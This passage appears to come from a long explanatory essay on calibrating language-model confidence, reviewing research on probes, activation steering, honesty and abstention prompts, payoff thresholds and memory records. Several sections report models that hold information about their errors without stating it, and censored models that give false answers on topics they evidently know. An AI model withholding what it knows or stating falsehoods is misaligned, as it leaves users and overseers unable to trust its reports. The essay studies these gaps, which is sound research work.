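| Does the model have information about its errors that it doesn't report? | Little that a prompt can reach | Yes, and a prompt can reach it | Perhaps, but too little to replace new information |
| What kind of shift does a fixed prompt produce? | Mostly uniform | Differential | Mostly uniform |
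| What do memory and tools add? | Often false assurance, without suitable training | Cues that help the model use what it has | Information if they are accurate and relevant |
| Do trained gains carry over to new tasks? | Yes | Yes, if training improves reporting | Only where past outcomes resemble new ones |

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can have information. The system can contain it, use it in keeping or dropping conclusions, or have it available to its self-assessment. Suppose the tax model's internal numbers follow a distinctive pattern whenever it is wrong about foreign pensions. A probe could find the pattern, so the system contains the information. If the pattern also leads the model to drop more of its bad drafts, the system uses the information. The model's written confidence could still be 90% throughout if the information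 doesn't reach its self-assessment. A successful probe shows only that the system contains the information, and the elicitation view also requires that a prompt can make it available to the self-assessment.

A better ECE doesn't show whether a prompt lowered confidence generally or changed it differently for right and wrong answers. The reframing by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues improves calibration, but they found no clear difference in how confidence changed between right and wrong answers. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a general drop in confidence, as one would expect on the two-part view.

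Memory can change a model's confidence even when the memory is inaccurate. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed models a record of past answers and asked them to predict their own performance. The predictions followed the record even when the researchers presented another model's record as the model's own. A bad record could therefore mislead the tax model as easily as a good one could inform it. Xuan and colleagues suggest a similar danger with search. A search nearly always returns something, so the model gets no signal of failure and may treat the act of searching as due diligence. They offer this as an explanation and did not test it separately.

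How much training offers beyond recalibration depends on whether its gains carry over to new kinds of question. If training helps only on questions like those it used, the company needs a new graded batch for each area of tax law, as it would for Platt scaling. Kapoor and colleagues report gains on new types of question. Xiao and colleagues found that their trained predictor transferred well to other models, but less well to other datasets.

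### Judging the model or the system

Suppose the tax model writes 95% for System C's stronger group of answers and 85% for the weaker one, the case that Platt scaling could correct. The company adds a small program that looks up how often past answers with the same stated confidence were right, and shows customers that figure instead. Once the program has enough history, customers see System C's numbers, but the model's own overconfidence gap is still 30 points.

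Foster and Hart prove that this works without assuming that the future resembles the past. Replacing each number with its group's true hit rate would remove the reliability term from the Brier score and leave the other terms unchanged. The program can't know the final hit rates in advance, so it uses the rates so far, and Foster and Hart show that the added Brier error per answer becomes negligible over time. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that the best achievable guarantee for the total added error over T answers grows like |Q| log T, where |Q| is the number of different confidence values the model uses. With five values and 10,000 answers, that is about 0.005 per answer, up to a constant factor. Using only a few round numbers therefore lets the program correct a model sooner, though it limits the model's discrimination.

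Whether to call this arrangement calibrated depends on what someone wants to know. An insurer that covers the company's mistakes should judge the whole system, since customers act on the corrected numbers. A firm that wants to rent the same model should judge the model alone, because the tax company keeps the table of hit rates. The program also needs records of which past answers were right, and in tax those may take years to become available.

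Judging the whole system, rather than the model alone, weakens the training view's claim about the level of confidence, because a lookup table can correct that level without changing the weights. But a system's calibration does not show that its model is good. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can guarantee long-run calibration with no knowledge of the subject.

The lookup program can't create discrimination so easily. At any given moment, it gives the same figure to all answers with the same stated confidence, so if the model writes 90% on all 100 answers, the program can't pick out the 40 that are wrong. It can reverse the order of two groups if answers at 95% turn out to be right less often than answers at 85%. Unlike Platt scaling with a positive slope, this can change AUROC.

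The company could instead train a second model on the tax model's past successes and failures, and show customers the second model's confidence. Xiao and colleagues would call the second model a correctness model, their term for any system that estimates whether an answer is right, including prompts, probes and correction formulas. The tax model's weights stay fixed, so the second model is part of its scaffolding, but the company still had to train it. Anyone who claims that scaffolding matches training therefore has to specify which model's weights stayed fixed.

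To compare a prompt with retraining fairly at the system level, the company should attach the same lookup program to both versions of the model and give it the same number of graded answers from each. If both versions are equally accurate and the retrained one still has the lower Brier score once the program has enough graded answers, retraining has improved how well the model sorts right answers from wrong ones.

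## Whether models hold information about their errors that they do not report

A fixed honesty instruction can bring out only information that the weights and the context already contain. It can therefore improve discrimination between right and wrong answers only if the model's activations differ between them, or if the instruction makes the model work through the problem again.

### Probes

For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of several thousand numbers, the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict whether the model's answer is right, while the model itself stays unchanged. A common form is

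p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one token, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts log-odds into a probability, as in Platt scaling. To build a probe, the tax company would grade a few thousand answers, record h for each, and fit w and b so that p comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

Probes often estimate whether an answer is correct better than the confidence a model states. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, fitted probes to two reasoning models, using 10,000 trivia questions and the activations just before the answer. They also tested the probes on factual questions from sets not used in the fitting. On one of these sets, EntityQuestions, the stated confidence of Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of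 0.913. Platt scaling could have corrected much of the ECE but not the AUROC, so the probe must have used information that the stated confidence lacked. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, also found that probes were much better calibrated in models that forecast real-world events. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an advantage for probes in all three domains it covered.

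Most of the information that Xi and colleagues found is about the question rather than a particular answer. An ordinary AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a signal that only picks out hard questions can get a high AUROC. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for the other model. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer. A probe like this could help the tax company decide which questions to send to an adviser, but not which of two draft answers to send to a customer.

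*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a different split, in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty when the comparison was across questions, but they still separated two answers to the same question. In both papers, much of what a probe detects is difficulty. Another model can often judge difficulty by reading the question, which may be why Xiao and colleagues found that a model generally predicts its own success no better than an unrelated model does.

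### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

To study why a model might state a worse estimate of its accuracy than the one it contains, Miao and Ungar looked for both estimates inside three small models, versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion weights. For accuracy, they had a model answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt, before any answer. For stated confidence, they used a different prompt, which asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, not to solve it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

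A probe's weights w define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's prediction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this result means that the two signals are nearly unrelated, not that they conflict. Miao and Ungar then extracted ten directions for each quantity and found much the same. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, compared with 79 for random sets.

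This could explain why prompts so often shift a model's stated confidence uniformly. Text that pushes the activations along the confidence direction will lower that number whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

The relationship also depended on the task. When the model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were slightly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of engagement instead of difficulty. But the model had to give its rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before it had written anything, so the request to do both tasks seems to have been enough to cause the reversal.

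### Activation steering

Probes show only a correlation. To test whether the confidence direction controls the written number, Miao and Ungar used activation steering, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They asked for ratings under eleven framings, ranging from a warning that the model was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities to no added text at all. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%. Averaging over questions gave a steering vector v, which they rescaled and added at one layer:

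new h = h + αv

On maths problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at α = −0.75 and 86% at α = 0.75. A vector built from maths problems also changed confidence on trivia questions.

A single α would move every rating in the same direction, so the full method has two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of success on a question, and isotonic regression corrects the estimate. The method then looks up the α that on average produces a confidence rating equal to the corrected estimate, and applies it while the model rates its confidence in a separate run. The final confidence is the average of 50 ratings. The table gives the ECE on maths problems.

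| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe the gain over unsteered stated confidence as 4 to 7 times, but in the table it is 4.0 times for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. Over SteerConf, a prompting method that combines ratings given under cautious and confident framings, the gain is 12.5, 7.4 and 1.8 times respectively. Miao and Ungar do not compare steering with a formula fitted to the unsteered ratings. The steered system learned from graded answers, and Platt scaling with the same answers might have removed much of the ECE too. The company could also skip the second stage and show customers the probe's estimate directly, since steering only makes the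 model write a number the probe has already supplied.

Activation steering falls between scaffolding and training. Like a prompt, it leaves the weights fixed and a developer can switch it off at once, but it requires access to the model's internals. Its success is evidence that a model's confidence can be made more accurate without retraining, but not that a prompt can do this.

### When the model forms the number

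A model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could evaluate the answer while producing it and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tests these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request.

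Steering at the line break nevertheless changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token before the rating also changed it, but in layers 30 to 35, while steering one token after the line break had no effect. Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence run lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two high-confidence answers had no comparable effect.

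They then blocked the flow of information between particular tokens. About 10% of ratings changed when the last token before the rating could no longer draw on the question and answer, no more than in a control condition. Up to 21% changed when it could no longer draw on the line break. That effect appeared only with a short prompt, probably because in a longer one the information could reach the rating through the tokens in between. So the model seems to form most of its evaluation straight after the answer, store it and retrieve it when asked. If so, rewording the request for confidence would come too late to improve the evaluation, and could mainly change how the model converts it into a number. An instruction placed before the question could still affect the evaluation.

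The stored evaluation is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. But the additional information may not be about correctness, because average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

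Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain is largely readiness to stand by the answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then separately chose whether to show each answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. In the four models that did not reason at length, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). An instruction that lowers stated confidence may therefore make a model more cautious without helping it find its mistakes.

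### Confidence and action

Some experiments show that a model's confidence affects whether it answers a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o factual multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence, measured from token probabilities and recalibrated, was about 77%. Steering Gemma 3 from low to high confidence cut the share of questions it declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that models making simple visual judgements withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally. GPT-4o's choices on the factual multiple-choice questions were much less efficient. It declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared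 with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

In other settings, models act against the confidence they report. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models for their confidence about future events, then showed them market odds and asked them to bet up to $100 in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. Most of the models could bet sensibly on a coin toss, so poor arithmetic isn't the main explanation. Learning from the odds isn't a sufficient explanation either. If a model believes an event is 80% likely and the market odds imply 60%, moving partway towards the market leaves its estimate above 60%, so it should still bet on the event.

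Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool for trivia questions, told them it was reliably correct, and asked them to use it only if unsure. They scored each model from −1 to 1 on how consistently it searched more when its confidence was lower. Most scores were positive but well below 1. Mistral's was close to zero when the researchers measured confidence by what the model stated, and so was Llama's when they used token probabilities. In another test, when told that their answers were wrong, the models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had doubted. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent in this test, while the two Gemini models did no better than the much smaller open models.

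Better calibration only weakly predicted more consistent action, with an average correlation of 0.17, though seven models are too few to estimate this precisely. Stated confidence had a much lower ECE than token probabilities (0.127 against 0.428) but matched the models' actions less closely (average consistency of 0.361 against 0.472). Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may have missed the confidence the models act on, and that there may be no single such quantity. The tax company therefore can't assume that a model with well-calibrated confidence scores will run a search when its score is low. It would be safer to have ordinary software start the search whenever the score falls below a threshold.

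### What a successful probe shows

Training a probe on thousands of graded answers identifies which of the many possible directions in a model's activations correlates with being right. A model prompted with a customer's question has no such labels, so it may be unable to use what the probe finds. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

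*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* gives a direct example of a model holding information about its errors that it does not report. Probes could predict whether an answer was correct from the activations one token after the line break, but steering the activations at that position had no effect on the model's confidence rating.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. In four small models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But they did no better than about chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. The models' stated confidence did not predict this either. It took only two values,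 and answers with either value were wrong about equally often. When the models redid the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%. Accuracy did not improve to match, so the signal the probe detected probably did not cause the wrong answers. A probe trained to predict wrong final answers, rather than to detect planted errors, might have predicted them better.

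The possible gain from a better prompt also varies between models. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of stated confidence, so a better prompt could improve stated confidence. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran's probe for correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as two kinds of stated confidence combined with token probabilities. If that probe found all the available information, even a perfect prompt could not have given the company more information about Gemma 4's errors than those outward signals already did. But a probe can miss information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found that activations just after the answer predicted which mistakes a model could correct, although none of the outward signals they tested did.

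## Honesty instructions and other prompts

The tax company could add four kinds of text to its system prompt in the hope of making the model more reliable:

- a general honesty instruction, such as "Always tell the truth";
- permission to decline, which tells the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know;
- payoffs, which state the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a declined question;
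- a request for a confidence score with each answer.

Other prompts change the model's task or role, for instance by telling a coding agent to look for bugs or by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

### Taking one prompt apart

*I-CALM* combines all four kinds of text in one prompt, then removes parts of it. The main test ran GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. A model that declined a question still had to give its best guess. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini. Every prompt except the bare question includes permission to decline. J again runs from 0, when the model declines without regard to correctness, to 1, when it declines every question it gets wrong and no others.

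| Prompt | Coverage | Errors among answers | J | ECE of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 0.04 | – |
| Permission to decline only | 29% | 22% | 0.35 | – |
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Full prompt without honesty principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Full prompt without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Full prompt without confidence request | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | – |
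| Confidence request with a cut-off | 56% | 32% | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Given plain permission to decline, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered 0.2%, or about 30 out of 14,267. The instruction doesn't specify how unsure a model has to be before it declines, and the three models behaved as though they had very different thresholds. If the tax company tested this instruction on one model and then switched to another, the new model might answer almost nothing.

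GPT-5 mini answered more questions when it was asked for a confidence score. Removing the request from the full prompt reduced coverage from 56% to 25% and also lowered J. *I-CALM* describes the score as a self-assessment that keeps the model from declining too often. But the required format puts the score after the answer, so the written number can't have guided the decision to answer. The request itself might have influenced that decision, perhaps because a low score lets the model express doubt without declining.

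Removing the five honesty principles raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 68% and the error rate among its answers from 36% to 42%, but ECE on those answers stayed at 0.15. The principles changed how often this model answered but had little effect on how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Removing the payoffs worsened that match, raising ECE to 0.21. These figures cover different sets of answers, because the model declined different questions under each prompt. ECE followed a similar pattern when the forced guesses were included, at 0.10 with the full prompt, 0.12 without the principles and 0.17 without the payoffs.

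The researchers built up the prompt in steps, starting with payoffs for right and wrong answers, then adding a reward for declining, and finally the principles. For Gemini and Llama, by contrast, the principles gave the largest single-step improvement in both ECE and J. So an honesty instruction that barely improves one model's ECE can improve another's more than any other part of the prompt.

### Better ranking or a different cut-off

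A higher J doesn't prove that discrimination improved, because J can also rise when a model ranks its answers exactly as before but uses a better cut-off. When the researchers plotted errors against the share of questions declined, GPT-5 mini's results under all the payoffs they tried lay close to a single curve, as one would expect if the prompts mainly moved the cut-off.

The last row of the table is a more direct test, in which the researchers asked for confidence scores without payoffs or principles and kept the highest-scoring answers until coverage matched that of the full prompt. For GPT-5 mini, this rule gave a lower error rate than the full prompt (32% against 36%). For Gemini the two were practically equal, at 33.0% and 32.2%. Only Llama did clearly better with the full prompt, with an error rate of 51.5% against 57.1%. Llama's choices to decline must have contained information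 that its stated scores lacked, which supports the elicitation view for that model.

*I-CALM* reports that the full prompt improved J by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative at the same coverage. J was 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama, so the average mostly reflects Llama, a small model from 2024. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of questions, the full prompt again did worse than the simple rule for GPT-5 mini (a J of 0.11 against 0.23) and much better for Llama (0.27 against 0.06).

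All three models also had a lower ECE with the full prompt than with the plain confidence request. On PopQA, with forced guesses included, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.10 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.39 to 0.33 for Gemini and from 0.53 to 0.45 for Llama. But the comparison doesn't include a fitted formula such as Platt scaling, which might have removed more of the error without a new prompt.

It is also unclear how much the content of the principles matters. With no principles, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, compared with 35.5% with all five. Each principle on its own reduced this to between 36.5% and 39.5%. "Do not make assumptions without evidence" was the most effective. "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding", which mentions neither truth nor doubt, did about as well as "Always tell the truth" (38.3% and 37.9%). *I-CALM* argues that different principles improve different outcomes.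 But any solemn instruction might make this model more cautious, and the ablation can't rule that out because it has no unrelated instruction as a control.

### Stated confidence targets

Permission to decline leaves the threshold to the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating it. Their suggested text begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and gives the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

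p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the break-even point is the stated target. With a target of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues proposed this mainly as a reform of benchmarks, so that a single model could guess when the target is zero and hold back when it is high. The tax company could use it to set the acceptable risk by changing one number, but only if the model has a reasonable estimate of p and compares it with t. A payoff is an incentive, and as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

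*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested stated targets on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The instructions offered partial credit for declining to answer, which after rescaling is equivalent to penalizing mistakes. All four models declined more as the target rose. The table gives average scores when each mistake loses 1 point, which corresponds to a target of 50%.

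| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Declining extra questions at random would have moved these scores towards zero. They rose instead, so unless the instruction also made the answers more accurate, the models mostly declined questions they would have got wrong. That is useful to a company, but a stricter cut-off could have the same effect without the models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The last column shows the scores when repeated sampling is added, with the model answering twice and declining if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Every score rose again, so this simple check caught wrong answers that the models had not declined under the stated rule alone.

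The results were worse at stricter targets. When the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so a system that declined every question would have beaten them. A model with accurate confidence estimates that followed the rule would have an expected score of at least zero.

### Whether models follow the number

The four frontier models at least moved in the right direction, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models mostly did not. The study tested twelve versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, taken from different stages of their training. With a stated target of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet raising the target from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8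 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

The same line raised the rate of declining from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule, so a company that saw more "I abstain" replies could think the model was following the target when it was reacting to the wording. Moon also looked for reversals, where a model declines a question at one target, such as 50%, but answers it at a higher one, such as 90%. A model that compared a fixed estimate with the target would never do this. Across five targets, the models made reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model made them on 40%.

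Perhaps the models understood the rule but had no usable estimate of their own chances. To test this, Moon showed them one of their answers, told them the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the target, they averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so it could make some use of a supplied probability. But that was not enough on ordinary questions, where raising the target from 50% to 90% increased its rate of declining by only 3.4 percentage points.

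Bigger penalties have also had little effect in other experiments. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave eleven models 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions. No model declined any question, although between 6% and 36% of their answers were wrong. GPT-4o did decline more often on graduate-level science questions, from 4.9% at baseline to 20.8% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. It still answered almost four-fifths of these very hard questions, which would make sense only if it were more than 99% confident in each answer. Moon cites a similar result from a test called RiskEval, in which the rate of declining barely changed with the stated penalty.

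The payoff experiments in *I-CALM* fit the same pattern. Mentioning a reward for declining had a large effect, but changing its size between 0.2 and 0.8 points had almost none. When a right answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 and declining earns γ, answering gives a higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above (1 + γ)/2. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.8 moves that threshold from 60% to 90%. GPT-5 mini should then have answered fewer questions, but under the full prompt the share it answered rose from 59% to 61%. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 points, with γ at 0.4, moves the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, but the error rate among the answers went from 41.8% to 42.5%.

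GPT-4o still seems to use its confidence to decide which questions to decline, without matching the cut-off to the number in the prompt. In the multiple-choice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, its recalibrated token-probability confidence predicted whether it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or any other factor they tested. But Moon notes that GPT-4o also declined 47% of questions when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%.

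If so, the company could leave the cut-off to ordinary software. Moon tested this by asking each model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct, and reading the probability of "correct" from the model's token probabilities. Moon then corrected these probabilities with a formula fitted to graded answers, and software withheld every answer whose corrected probability was below the target. At a target of 50%, the software answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while models given the "I abstain" line answered 7% with 82% accuracy. The software scored higher under the stated rule because it answered far more questions. When both methods answered the same share of questions, Moon found no clear difference in accuracy, so the software was not detectably better at choosing which questions to answer.

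Like other recalibration methods, the software can do badly on questions unlike those it was fitted on. When Moon fitted the formula on ordinary trivia and applied it to PopQA at a target of 75%, the software did worse than the "I abstain" line and worse than declining every question. Developers can instead train a model to follow stated targets, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) does.

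### Prompts that ask for caution

A company can also try to change the confidence score directly, without trying to change when the model answers. Small changes to the request for a score seem to do little. *I-CALM* tried four paraphrases with GPT-4o mini on PopQA, and the Brier score stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100 also made little difference.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, used much blunter wording. Their "very cautious" prompt tells the model to give low confidence to most of its answers. In their example, GPT-3.5 does an object-counting task. The answers it gave with 100% confidence were right only about half the time under the ordinary prompt, but about 90% of the time under the cautious one. Answers given with 10% confidence under the cautious prompt were right about 10% of the time. ECE fell by 16% and AUROC rose by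 29%.

The rise in AUROC means the cautious prompt improved discrimination here, probably because the ordinary prompt produced so many scores of 100% that right and wrong answers were tied, and pressure to go lower separated some of them. The elicitation view predicts this kind of success, since the instruction was the same for every question. However, the result comes from one old model on one task, which Zhou and colleagues chose as an illustration, and a model that already uses more of the scale has fewer ties for such a prompt to break.

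The full SteerConf method asks each question under five prompts, from very cautious to very confident, and combines the results:

c = μ × κ_ans × κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + s/μ)

Here μ is the average of the five confidence scores, s is their standard deviation, and κ_ans is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Suppose the tax model gives scores of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of its five answers agree. Then μ is 0.75, s is 0.17 and κ_conf is 0.81, so the combined confidence is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.49. If the model gave the same answer and score under all five prompts, the combined confidence would equal the average score.

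Zhou and colleagues report improvements of up to 39.8% in ECE, for GPT-3.5 on school maths problems, and up to 43.3% in AUROC, for GPT-4 on object counting. Disagreement between the five answers provides information about the particular question, so the method can improve discrimination, though some of the improvement comes from repeated sampling rather than the wording. Part of the effect on ECE comes from the formula itself. Neither κ can exceed 1, so the formula can lower the average score but not raise it, which helps when a model is overconfident and hurts when it isn't. In Miao and Ungar's comparison, SteerConf improved the ECE of Mistral and Qwen but worsened Llama's.

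### Honesty without calibration

Making a model more honest does not necessarily make it better calibrated. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently know some of the facts. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 such questions and checked the replies against more than 1,500 facts. The best system prompt they found for the larger model began "Be completely honest", while the best for the smaller one told it to act as a neutral encyclopedia. Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects worked much better for the smaller model. It raised the share of facts the model recovered over ten replies per question from 26% to 73%, more than any other method,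 including the system prompt. Examples in the prompt also helped, even when they came from random chats unrelated to truthfulness, so some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship instead of by encouraging honesty. In each case the model stated more of what it already knew, but the scores count facts and involve no probabilities, so the smaller model could have improved this much while remaining just as overconfident in its sincere mistakes.

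## Persistent memory and records of past results

Unlike a fixed honesty instruction, persistent memory can change after every answer, and its effect on calibration depends on what it contains. The tax company could store:

- facts about the customer, such as where she lives and what she owns;
- notes and procedures from earlier work, such as how to submit a form through the tax office's website;
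- a record of the model's own predictions and their outcomes, such as "foreign pension, 80% confident, wrong".

Only the record of predictions pairs confidence with outcomes. Customer facts and procedures can make answers more accurate, but they contain no information about how often the model's answers are correct when it assigns them 80% confidence.

### How a record should change an estimate

Suppose the record shows nine answers at 80% confidence, of which four were right. If 80% were accurate, a result this bad or worse would occur only about 2% of the time, so the next 80% should be lower. A simple way to work out how much lower is to treat the original figure as though it came from m earlier answers, 80% of them right, and add the nine new ones:

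new estimate = (0.8m + 4) / (m + 9)

With m = 10 the new estimate is 12/19, or 63%. With m = 2, which gives the original figure much less weight, it is 51%.

This correction treats every answer at 80% alike, and post hoc recalibration could make the same correction without showing the record to the model. The record is more useful if it includes the questions. If all five mistakes were about foreign pensions and all four successes were about home offices, a model that reads the record could lower its confidence on pensions alone, a differential shift that the formula can't produce.

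### Nine contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from their results in this way. They first measured confidence without giving the models any record of past results. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before writing any code. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most separated the tasks they could solve from the others better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

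In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, then earned $1 if the code passed every test and lost $1 if it didn't. The offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context.

Barkan and colleagues built the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced some tasks when testing GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. They used each of the 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so half the tasks at every position were solvable, whatever had come before. A model that accepted every offer would make no profit on average, and a perfect predictor would average 50 cents per offer.

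GPT 4.1's predicted success rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of offers, which is the ideal share. Its profit rose, but its AUROC did not. AUROC improved slightly for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones. Every model remained overconfident, with an average prediction above 50% even on the ninth offer.

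Sonnet 3.5 could earn more without getting better at telling solvable offers from unsolvable ones. A model that accepts a share s of the solvable offers and a share f of the unsolvable ones makes an average profit of (s − f)/2 dollars. This is half of J, which a better cut-off alone can raise. Barkan and colleagues likewise attribute the large gains of the Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 mainly to accepting fewer offers.

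Acceptance fell much more than stated confidence did. The models were averse to risk, and their decisions closely followed a cut-off on their stated confidence, unlike the bets in the experiment by Pal and colleagues. A small drop in confidence could therefore push many offers below the cut-off.

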